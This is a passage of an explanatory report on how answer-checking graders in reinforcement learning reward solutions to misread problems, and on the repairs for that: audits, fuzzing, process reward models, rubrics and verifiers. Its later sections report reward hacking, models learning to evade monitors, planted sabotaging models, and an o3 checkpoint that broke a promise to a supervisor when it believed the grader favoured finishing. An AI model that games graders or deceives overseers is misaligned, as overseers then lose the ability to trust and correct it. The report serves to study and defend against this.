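The paper derives a rough threshold: a wrong answer tends to spread if the share of its occurrences on problems that accept it exceeds the model's overall pass rate. This is close to the condition for a misreading on a single problem, except that the collision probability is measured across the whole training set. Other influences in the model were about as strong, so the threshold indicates the direction of change but can't predict its rate.

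Some misreadings are therefore much riskier than others. A model that confuses two nouns passes on the bookshelf problem but fails on most others, so training discourages the confusion. Reading "at most" as "fewer than" usually gives an answer that is off by one, which an exact checker rejects. The loose checker that Xin tested accepts an off-by-one answer whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. In a training set with many large answers, that misreading could pass often enough for training to reinforce it.

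Solving only a special case, as in the quadratic-function example, may be the riskiest habit, because the same shortcut can get past the grader on many contest problems. None of these experiments tested this directly.

#### The starting mix and the length of training

Li and colleagues consider RLVR with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In theory, at the ideal end point of this training, failures are rarer but the accepted answers to each problem have the same mix as before. A problem that started with 30 sound passes for every misread one would still have that ratio. Zhang found a similar result, although those runs used no such penalty.

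Real training takes a limited number of steps and can end up elsewhere. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for the share of accepted errors to grow. It depends partly on the share itself, since errors that already make up more of the passes contribute more to each update. It also depends on whether changes that make correct work more likely than rejected work also favour accepted errors over correct work. If those changes instead favour correct work over accepted errors strongly enough, the share of errors shrinks.

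In a simple simulation, the effect of training on correctness depended on the share of accepted responses that were errors at the start. At 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. These thresholds are specific to the simulation, but the results add to the concern about hard problems, where wrong-problem passes can outnumber sound ones.

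The same team then trained a small language model to replace digits by a set of rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. Before RLVR, the researchers trained the model on correct, hint-copying and rejected responses, with as many copied hints as correct responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

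They countered this by checking a random quarter of the accepted responses and adding a correction that made the errors they found less likely. The model then got 95.2% correct, compared with 97.2% when they checked every accepted response. Their labels were exact, but people looking for misreadings will sometimes disagree or make mistakes.

More training doesn't always make the problem worse. In the arithmetic experiment, the model was exploiting the near-miss errors within about 50 steps. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, the gap opened at around step 250, and Zhang saw no growth after step 800. These step counts aren't comparable because the models and settings differ so much. The size of each step also matters. In the multiplication experiment, even wrong answers that passed on only one problem spread at the two highest learning rates. A rising pass rate raises the threshold that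 an error has to clear, so training can spread an error early and suppress it later.

### Which experiments rewarded the wrong problem

Most of these experiments studied false passes of other kinds, or combined any misreadings with other errors.

| Study | False passes that earned a reward | Misread or substituted questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Right answers with reasoning that an AI judge rejected | Possibly some, but not counted |
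| Ding and colleagues | Right answers from guessing, skipped steps and other flaws | Possibly some, but not counted |
| Zhang | Wrong programs that passed weak tests | Possibly some, but not counted |
| Egashira and colleagues | Answers near the correct value or containing a trigger word | No |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Programs that passed because the model overwrote the tests | No |
| Li and colleagues | Planted wrong products | No |
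| Moya and colleagues | Copied hints with the right last two digits | Similar to a substituted question |

The copied hints meet the editing test for a wrong-problem pass, because the response would be correct if the model had been prompted to repeat the hint. The case is artificial because the researchers planted the hints and had already trained the model to copy them. The train puzzles are the clearest example of a substituted question under RLVR, because the model gave a list when its task was to give a rule.

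None of these experiments measured how often a model misread ordinary problems before and after training. A direct test could train one copy of a model on problems where a known misreading gives the right answer, and another copy on variants where it gives a wrong one, as in the earlier section on changing the question. Both copies would then attempt new problems where the misreading gives a wrong answer. If the first copy misread more of them, the reward would be the likely cause.

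### Finding the exposure before training

A team can find many of these errors before it trains on them. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. A task's leakiness was the share of passing programs that failed the stronger tests. Leakiness closely predicted where false positives would be rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

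The errors were concentrated in few enough tasks to make repairs practical. Fixing the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false positives, though on some of those tasks the stronger tests were wrong. The audit identifies where training will reward bad work, but it can't measure how much harm those rewards will do.

The same method works for wrong-problem passes if a person labels the accepted samples, or if the team has a variant of the problem for which the two readings give different answers. Sixteen samples will miss some of these passes. If a model misreads a problem in 5% of its attempts and the misreading always gives the same answer as the correct reading, the chance that none of the 16 samples contains it is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. Zhang had a similar difficulty when attempts made during training revealed false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean.

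Another way to test a grader is fuzzing, which means giving it answers designed to expose its errors. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, takes problems with known answers and generates altered responses with, for example, contradictory answers, nearby values or missing fields. A grader and a stricter version of it then score each response. If only the ordinary grader accepts a wrong response, the disagreement points to a check that the ordinary grader lacks.

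In one example, a deliberately careless mathematics checker accepted 83% of the wrong responses because it took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a stricter numerical comparison reduced it to zero. For code, the false-positive rate fell from 55% to 26% when the grader stopped treating printed text as the result, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests.

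Ray also ran Math-Verify, the open-source checker described at the start, on 60 responses that the stricter rules counted as wrong. It accepted 10, which all contained the correct value in a sentence but didn't mark it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task required. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read fewer answer formats, which can cause correct answers to be marked wrong in training.

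Fuzzing of this kind finds faults in how a grader parses and compares answers. It won't find a misreading of the problem that produces the right number in the right format. To find those, the test generator has to alter the question, for example by swapping two nouns, dropping a condition or changing "at most" to "fewer than", then solve the altered problem and compare the result with the stored answer. This would expose the fault in the bookshelf problem without any attempts from the model.

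Altering questions automatically will produce many collisions that no model would cause. Li and colleagues give a reason to start with errors that the model already makes on many problems. They compared two repairs to their multiplication grader that removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. The first removed a wrong answer that passed on every problem, and the second removed wrong answers that each passed on only one. After training, the model trained with the first repair was 8 points more accurate at the lower learning rate and 38 points more accurate at the higher one. The grader's scores stayed above 97% in both cases, so the training reward would not have shown which repair was better.

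## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

The repairs described so far change the problem, the tests or the answer key, but the grader still checks only the result. A developer can also have the grader check the reasoning. Models trained with such graders usually get more answers right. But these graders mostly look for invalid steps, and when a model misreads the problem, every step after the misreading may be valid.

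### How process supervision began

In the 2022 paper *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewards for right answers with human feedback on each step, using school-level word problems. Both methods led to similar answer accuracy, and rewarding answers took less labelling. But making reasoning errors rare among right answers required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them. Their best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions with right answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. These figures don't separate misread problems from bad reasoning.

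Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps and trained a process reward model on them. Choosing from 1,860 attempts at each problem, the model picked a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. These figures don't measure how many of the chosen solutions had sound reasoning. The team also concentrated its labelling on convincing solutions with wrong answers, so the training data had fewer examples of right answers reached through bad steps.

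The safety argument came from Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They argued that a system built from steps people can understand and check is safer than one trained end to end on results. Training on results favours whatever scores well, which could be disastrous if the system is powerful and the measure is faulty. Supervising the process also helps with tasks such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can check the result in time. The argument depends on people being able to judge the steps. Most of the graders below are models, so it applies to them only as far as their judgements match a careful person's.

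### Step scores, rubrics and whole-solution verifiers

A process reward model scores each step after reading the problem and everything written so far. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a flawed solution to a puzzle about four coins. The coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and weighs too much or too little. The problem asks for the fewest weighings that will identify it. The solution puts the 1- and 2-gram coins on one side and the 3- and 5-gram coins on the other, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine. It then draws conclusions from which side is heavier and gives the correct answer, two. A process reward model should give a low score to the step that describes the first weighing.

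How a developer combines the step scores affects which solutions pass. Suppose the first step of a solution to the bookshelf problem wrongly replaces "atlases" with "novels" and scores 0.1, and the next four steps are valid and score 0.95 each. The average is 0.78, which looks acceptable, but multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives 0.08. The longer the solution, the less one bad step lowers the average.

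A rubric grader uses a marking scheme written for one problem. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point scheme for each training problem. Their template gives one point for identifying the objective and a strategy, six for the calculations, and three for connecting the calculations to the conclusion. The scheme has to accept any valid method. A small model then reads the problem, the scheme and a solution, and grades the solution.

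They compared this grader with a process reward model and with a small model that had only a list of common flaws. On a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the rubric grader scored 0.69, the model with the list 0.55, and the process reward model 0.38. The rubric grader had also learned from marks given by Gemini, a much stronger model, and the researchers acknowledge they can't separate this advantage from the value of the rubrics. Of the solutions with full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

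The remaining option is a verifier that reads the whole solution. Reasoning models often write pages of abandoned attempts, which are slow to check and hard to follow. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) have one model condense each solution to the steps that lead to the answer. Their verifier then identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. Experts labelled more than 40,000 condensed solutions for its training, most of them chosen because earlier versions of the verifier gave inconsistent verdicts on them.

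On a test set of 1,200 undergraduate-level solutions, half of them flawed, the published figures imply that OPV accepted about 18% of the flawed solutions, while a process reward model more than twice its size accepted about 73%. OPV also rejected about 27% of the sound solutions, compared with 6% for the process reward model. Condensing a solution adds another risk, because the summary can leave out a necessary step or the error itself.

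In *PRIME*, Wang and colleagues tested 34 graders on the science and mathematics solutions described earlier. A grader's overall verdict was correct if it accepted a solution with a right answer and sound working, or rejected any other solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 88.6%, while Math-Verify, which compares only answers, got 65.9%. The table shows six of the other graders and how often each caught a "lucky guess", a right answer with flawed working.

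| Grader | Correct overall verdicts | Lucky guesses caught |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% |

Overall accuracy varies by only 8 points, but the share of lucky guesses caught varies tenfold. Lucky guesses make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so a grader can miss nearly all of them and still look fairly accurate. Anyone choosing a grader to catch false passes should measure its accuracy on them separately.

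The 45.9% for GPT-OSS-120B probably understates its ability, because the model's own conflicting verdicts determined which solutions went into the benchmark. It should do better on ordinary solutions.

### Using the graders in training

Wang and colleagues also trained models with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, using either a reward that required only a right answer or one that also required sound reasoning. Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 47.1% across seven benchmarks with the stricter reward, compared with 43.2% with the answer-only reward. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 37.1%, but its score on SuperGPQA, a science benchmark, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. All seven benchmarks are scored on final answers, so these results don't show whether the model's reasoning improved.

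The grading instructions published with *PRIME* require the grader to treat the working as correct if a solution doesn't show any. If the training run used the same instructions, a model could have earned the full reward by giving only the answer. A developer who wants to reward reasoning should require the model to show its working.

#### Rubric rewards

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, one on final answers and one on rubric marks. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the copy trained on final answers produced at least one AI-approved solution for 26.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, and the copy trained on rubric marks did so for 62.6%. "Miracle steps", the abrupt jumps to a right answer, fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed working.

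Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the examples used to train the rubric grader, and judged the results, so part of the gain could come from learning what Gemini rates highly. The human labels described earlier provide a check on this because they cover both copies.

| Training reward | Accepted | Sound | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 | 37.7% |
| Rubric marks | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33.5% |

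Rubric training produced more sound solutions but almost the same number of flawed ones, and the small drop in the flawed share could be due to chance. This is consistent with the AIME result, which measures only whether at least one of many attempts succeeds. But such a small drop suggests that a single pass from the rubric-trained model isn't much more trustworthy than one from the other model.

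The 71% fall in miracle steps is also based on an incomplete count. The researchers wanted to study flaws that the rubric could detect, so they excluded solutions that Gemini had given full rubric marks, along with any miracle steps in them.

#### Filtering the attempts

Ye and colleagues keep the step scores out of the reward and use them to choose which attempts to train on. Their method, PROF, works as follows:

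1. The model makes more attempts at a problem than the training step needs.
2. A final-answer checker separates them into right and wrong.
3. A process reward model scores every step, and the method averages the scores for each attempt.
4. Among the right answers, the method keeps the attempts with the highest averages. Among the wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages.
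5. The model trains on a roughly equal number of right and wrong answers, with the usual reward for each.

An AI judge found flaws in 26.3% of the solutions that reached the right answer when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was tested before training. Discarding the lower-scoring half of these solutions removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the scores helped only moderately. By these figures, about 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed, and the filter also discarded about 44% of the sound ones.

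Even this rough filter helped. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.7% accuracy on five benchmarks when trained with the filter and 49.9% when trained without it. After training, the judge found flaws in 6% of the model's right answers with the filter and 8% without it. Both rates are far below the 26.3% from before training, which supports Wen and colleagues' argument that rewarding answers can improve reasoning indirectly, although the samples from before and after training may not be comparable.

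Adding the averaged step scores directly to the reward taught the model to write long, repetitive solutions that received high scores, and its accuracy fell to 47.3%. A small Llama model's accuracy fell from 23.6% to 15.7%.

None of these training experiments counted how often a model misread the problem. Their results show that grading the reasoning can help a model get more right answers, but not that it makes the model more likely to solve the problem it was given.

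### Objections to grading the reasoning

DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model mainly on automatic checks of results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why the company gave up on process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned scorer also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek accepted that such scorers can help to rank finished answers, but considered the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training.

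#### Cost

The computing needed to grade reasoning depends heavily on the method. Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score every step would take about 200 calls per problem (ten solutions of 20 steps each), while a rubric takes one call to write and a cheap model can apply it. Ye and colleagues report that PROF still beat ordinary training by almost 2 points when both had the same computing budget.

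Whole-solution verifiers can require much more compute. In the largest experiment by Wu and colleagues, OPV checked each of 64 solutions 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 55.2% for a single attempt to 73.3%, but a majority vote among the 64 answers alone reached about 67%, so the verifier accounted for less than half of the improvement.

#### Poor labels

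Even careful human labels contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues published, are wrong.

Automatic labels have a worse problem for catching misreadings. A common method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step, and scores the step by how often the final answer is right. Suppose a solution to the bookshelf problem has just stated that 20 books are not novels. Every competent continuation will reach 9/20 and then 29, so the step gets a perfect score. Because the label comes from the final-answer checker, it misses the same errors. Ye and colleagues use this measure as evidence that PROF improves reasoning, but it can't show whether PROF reduces misreadings that always give the right answer.

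Expert labels avoid this fault, and the gap between OPV and the process reward model suggests the labels are worth having. Wu and colleagues had three experts judge each solution and kept only the solutions on which enough of them agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but may leave out the subtle cases.

#### Process scores that models can game

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models. Changing a solution's style hardly affected its score, as a developer would want. But the models detected corrupted logic inconsistently, and an automated search could find text that raised the scores of invalid solutions. The researchers conclude that these models are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers".

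Training can expose the same weaknesses without an attacker. Gupta and Joshi describe a model from the same study that was trained against a process reward model and lost 43% of its reward gain once its solutions were rephrased. In another experiment they cite, replacing the outcome reward with a process reward model cut accuracy on school-level problems from 71% to 31%.

One response is to limit how the scores are used, as PROF does. Another method in the survey uses the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem fails, which prevented the hacking seen when the scores were the reward. But this method doesn't address false passes, because it uses the step scores only when no attempt has passed.

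Rubrics can also fail when a strong judge applies them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical questions in which such a judge did not become less accurate during training. Yet judges working without the rubrics preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The rubrics had evidently left out something that mattered, so the tested question differed from the intended one, and a better judge couldn't fix that.

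#### Written reasoning and actual reasoning

A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Ye and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues in which models' explanations left out features of the prompt that had biased their answers, and work by Paul and colleagues in which models didn't reliably use their own intermediate steps. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to hide what it is doing. A model that remembers an answer might therefore learn to write a plausible derivation for it.

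The written reasoning may not show how the model found its answer, and how much this matters depends on what the grade is for. If someone only needs a valid argument, the model's method doesn't matter, just as a mathematician can use a correct proof without knowing how its author thought of it. If the grade is meant to predict how the model will do on a new problem, the method matters, and neat working is weaker evidence. Misreadings are easier to study because the text shows which question the argument answers, even if it doesn't show what led the model to that question.

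### When the grader shares the misreading

A grader that skims the problem, or relies on the solution's description of it, will approve every step of the solution that counts novels instead of atlases. Making such a grader better at catching invalid steps can raise the share of passes that answer the wrong question. On the hard problem set from the section on labelling, a grader that rejected all the flawed reasoning but none of the misreadings would raise that share from 44% to 62%, although the share of sound solutions would also rise. The AI verifier that accepted 50 valid solutions to unintended versions of Erdős problems failed in this way.

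Other evidence shows that a verifier can detect at least some changes to the problem. Wu and colleagues ran OPV on about 674,000 mathematics solutions from a public training dataset in which only the final answers had been checked. It flagged 53,700, or 8.0%. Experts read 50 of the flagged solutions and agreed that 44 were flawed. Ten of them had modified the problem, and another nine had added false conditions.

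Unlike the figures from most of the mathematics audits, these numbers allow a rough estimate of how common wrong-problem passes are. If the 50 were typical of the flagged solutions, about 1.6% of the whole dataset were right answers to a modified problem. The 95% interval, which reflects only the small sample, is roughly 0.9% to 2.6%. Solutions with false added conditions would make up another 1.4%. Some of those are also wrong-problem passes, because a solver that adds a condition may have solved only a special case. The estimate leaves out every solution to an altered problem that OPV accepted.

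Models may often misread a problem in the same way because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Adding more judges is therefore a poor substitute for finding one that reads the problem differently.

A model may also grade badly on the problems it can't solve itself. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, asked GPT-5 to find the first error in a written solution or report that there was none. On competition problems, it was correct 70.5% of the time when it had solved the problem itself and 24.6% when it had not. The experiment has a confounder, so this gap is weaker support for shared errors than it looks. GPT-5 did well on flawless solutions (87.4%) and very badly on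 flawed ones (7.4%), so the gap could appear simply because the problems it solved came with more flawless solutions.

The 7.4% figure is doubtful. In one example, GPT-4, the other model in the study, describes the right error but gives a step number one higher than the label. The labels count steps from zero, and GPT-4 may have counted from one. GPT-5's score of 30.5% for solving the problems is also implausibly low. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether solvers and graders misread the same problems.

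The grader's instructions matter too. Under those published with *OPV*, the grader should consider every possible interpretation of an ambiguous problem and check whether the solution fits any of them. This is fair to a solver who couldn't know which one the author meant, but a grader following this rule would also accept solutions to many of the unintended readings of the Erdős problems. A developer who needs an answer to the intended question should settle the interpretation before grading, or record passes on unintended readings separately.

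### Restating the question before comparing

A more direct test is to have the question written out twice, once from the problem and once from the solution, and then compare the two versions. This follows the order recommended for human labellers, and RCOT automated part of it by rebuilding the problem from a model's solution. The following version keeps the two readings apart:

1. One model sees only the problem. It writes down the quantity requested, every condition, and the form of the answer.
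2. Another model sees only the calculation, after a program has removed any copied problem text or opening restatement. It writes down the question that the calculation answers.
3. A third model compares the two versions. To report a conflict, it must quote the words in the problem and the step in the solution that disagree.
4. If there is a conflict, a person reads the solution or builds a variant on which the two questions have different answers.

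For the bookshelf problem, the first model should write "the ratio of atlases to all the other books", and the second should write "the ratio of 9 books to the other 20". The problem says there are 9 novels and 7 atlases, so comparing them reveals the conflict even though both ratios lead to 29.

The second model mustn't see the original problem. Models that translate proofs into Lean often restore content that researchers have deliberately changed, and a model describing a solution could make the same kind of repair. Even if the problem is hidden, the model could recognise a famous one from the calculation. Using models from different developers may also reduce shared misreadings, although the study of AI judges suggests the models won't be fully independent.

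A rubric already catches some misreadings because its author reads the problem without seeing the solution. If the marking scheme for the bookshelf problem requires the solver to find that 22 books are not atlases, the novels solution loses marks. A scheme that only requires "a correct subtraction" would miss the error. Mang and colleagues gave a point for identifying the objective, but a solution can copy the question to earn that point and then calculate something else. They also discarded problems on which Gemini's answer didn't match the reference answer, which removes many of Gemini's misreadings but not those that give the right number.

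A developer can measure how well any of these graders detects misreadings by changing the problem and leaving the solution alone. For example, the developer could take a sound solution to the original bookshelf problem about atlases, then replace "atlases" with "novels" in the final sentences of the problem. The correct answer is still 29 and the arithmetic is still valid, but the solution now answers the wrong question, so a grader that accepts it has missed the change. Repeating this on several hundred problems, with unchanged pairs mixed in, would give both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate.

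These edits would be cleaner than natural misreadings, so the results might overstate how well the grader performs. The edits would still test whether a judge compares the solution with the problem, which the usual benchmarks don't. Taşaltı and colleagues planted wrong digits in solutions, which tests whether a judge follows the arithmetic.

Even a fairly good test would need a person to review its flags. Suppose it catches three-quarters of the wrong-problem passes and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. On the hard problem set, assuming there is no other flawed reasoning, it would leave 20 of the 80 wrong-problem passes and 45 of the 50 sound ones, cutting the wrong-problem share from 62% to 31%. On the easy set, which has 600 sound passes and 20 wrong-problem ones, it would flag 60 sound passes and 15 wrong-problem ones, so automatically rejecting every flagged solution would discard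 four sound solutions for each wrong-problem one.

Restating the question can't fix a badly worded problem. If the text leaves out a condition that the author intended, both models will leave it out too, and the comparison will show no conflict. Someone has to check the text against what the author intended.

### Which repair fits which failure

| Repair | Failure it fixes | What can still get through |
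|---|---|---|
| Ask for the full result, such as 7/22 instead of 29, and compare it exactly | Collisions caused by the answer format or a loose checker | Misreadings with the same full result, such as the tower of 24s |
| Change the problem so that the two readings have different answers | A suspected misreading, or confusion with a familiar problem | Misreadings that nobody anticipated |
| Run the output on a second case | Programs that ignore a condition, and lists given in place of rules | Outputs that happen to fit both cases |
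| Write tests that reject deliberately incomplete patches | Code that leaves out part of the request | Omissions that nobody tried |
| Have an expert read the Lean statement, and look for proofs of two different answers | Mistranslated theorems | Subtle mistranslations with only one provable answer |
| Supply conventions and compare every place where the author stated the problem | Literal but unintended readings | Intentions that the author never wrote down |
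| Use a process reward model to filter attempts | Some invalid steps and unsupported jumps | Fluent but invalid reasoning, and valid work on the wrong question |
| Mark with a rubric written for the problem | Missing cases and unjustified steps, and misreadings if the rubric names the quantities to find | Misreadings shared by the rubric's author |
| Use a verifier that reads the whole solution | False steps, and some altered problems or added conditions | Misreadings that the verifier shares |
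| Restate the question separately from the problem and the solution, then compare | Misreadings and substituted questions | Misreadings that the models share, and errors in the problem text |

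## Deciding how much a passing grade can support

What you can conclude from a pass depends on the problems as well as the grader. With the same checker, about 3% of passing answers on the invented easy problem set used earlier were to the wrong question, compared with about 62% on the hard one.

An error rate of 3% may be acceptable for one decision and far too high for another. People who oversee AI systems use passing grades to compare models, reward them in training, and decide whether to release a system or trust it with a task.

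### Comparing models

If the same share of every model's passes is false, all the scores are too high but the ranking is still right. False passes matter most when their rate differs between models, because the ranking can then be wrong. Suppose model A passes 60% of tasks and 3% of its passes are false, while model B passes 62% and 10% of its passes are false. B scores higher on the benchmark, but A has more sound passes, 58.2% of tasks compared with B's 55.8%.

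The extra check worth doing is to have people read a random sample of passes from each model without knowing which model wrote what. Reading 200 passes from each would probably show that B's passes are less reliable. It wouldn't settle the ranking, because sampling error alone gives the corrected gap of 2.4 points a margin of about 3 points. Reading only the tasks on which the two models got different grades takes less work, but it misses tasks that both models passed and only one solved.

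Some leaderboards now correct for cheating. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis changed its Coding Agent Index in August 2026. Attempts at one of the index's benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, now score zero if the company finds reward hacking, which includes fetching a reference solution from the web. This correction doesn't remove credit for right answers that came from misreading the problem. It also depends on an audit, and audits can be wrong. Some researchers avoid this by planting a loophole in the test environment so that a program can record every use of it. The nearest equivalent for misreadings is a variant of the problem on which the correct reading and the misreading lead to different answers.

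### Rewarding models in training

In training, the worst errors are those that pass on many tasks, especially tasks the model usually fails, because the reward can train the model to repeat them. Looking for these errors in the tasks takes much less time than looking in the attempts. A run with 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts per group and ten passes through the data produces 1.6 million attempts. At five minutes each, reading every attempt would take about 133,000 hours, while checking the wording and answer of every task would take about 830. A team can reduce that further by starting with tasks where the untrained model's accepted answers look doubtful.

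*Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report on a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, describes an audit that checked complete attempts for reward hacking. It was concentrated in particular tasks, and the developers attribute most of the cases to defects in the tasks and the grading software.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that adding a monitor that penalises bad attempts can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. It also prevented some hacks that the monitors had missed, though only in small models with simple monitors.

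A penalty for misreadings could fail in a similar way, by discouraging the misreadings the judge detects while still rewarding the ones it makes itself. Moya and colleagues did get good results by feeding audit findings back into training. A team that does this should also keep a second audited sample that never affects the reward. Otherwise, it can't tell whether training has removed the misreadings or only the ones its first audit could catch.

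### Releasing a system or trusting it with a task

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it wrote that flawed evaluations can give a false understanding of capabilities, "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI uses test results to make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks, so a grading fault can affect what it releases.

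Whether a wrong pass or a wrong failure is the dangerous error depends on what the test measures. When a test measures whether a model could do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, the dangerous error is a wrong failure, because a model that fails only because the test is broken looks safer than it is. A pass for solving the wrong problem makes the model look more capable of harm than the test has shown, which may delay a release needlessly. When a test measures whether a model does a job reliably or follows its instructions, a pass counts in favour of release, so a pass for solving the wrong problem is the dangerous error. Reviewers with limited time should therefore read the failures on tests of harmful abilities and the passes on tests of reliability or instruction-following.

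For routine work, the value of a human check is simple to estimate. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 80% of wrong-problem passes, and acting on such a pass costs $1,000. On the easy set, 20 of the 620 passes answer the wrong problem, so a review saves about $26 on average, less than its price. On the hard set, where 80 of the 130 passes do, it saves about $490. Reviews on the easy set are worth the price only if acting on a wrong-problem pass costs more than about $1,900. This estimate leaves out the cost of wrongly rejecting sound work.

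The risk of a release decision is harder to estimate, because the worst outcomes are severe and nobody knows how likely they are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its own pre-release audit by planting three models that sabotage their users' work. The automated auditor found one, and a person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour. The human reader was essential, but the automated scores kept the amount of reading manageable.

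### Models that work for the grader

A model can also pass a release test by responding to the grader instead of the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking. It defines the term as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one transcript, a user asks for a random odd number, stray metadata indicates that a grader rewards even numbers, and the model understands the request but answers 4.

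When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that follows the developer's intentions. More passes on the same test can't separate the two. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents:

- For the first copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops.
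- For the second copy, the documents reversed the two preferences.

The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions. If the first used them in 70% of its programs and the second in 25%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 45 percentage points. The grader's preference should conflict with the users', because a model that had only read about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

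The team applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. This time the documents described a grader that rewards either finishing the task or being honest, and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the opposite.

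| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looked honest when honesty seemed to earn the reward, so an honesty test alone would have been weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The result is limited because the checkpoints had no safety training and the upward trend was stronger on some coding tests than on others. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies partly accounts for this, since both were given documents about honesty.

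Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to cheat also raised the measure, increasing the average gap from 33 to 86 points. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

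OpenAI has published less direct evidence about released models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports better results on a new set of alignment tests, but says that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, limits what these results show.

#### Current rates of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results, including 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

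The scenarios come from only 11 environments, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker can distinguish the best models from the worst but not from models with similar scores. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

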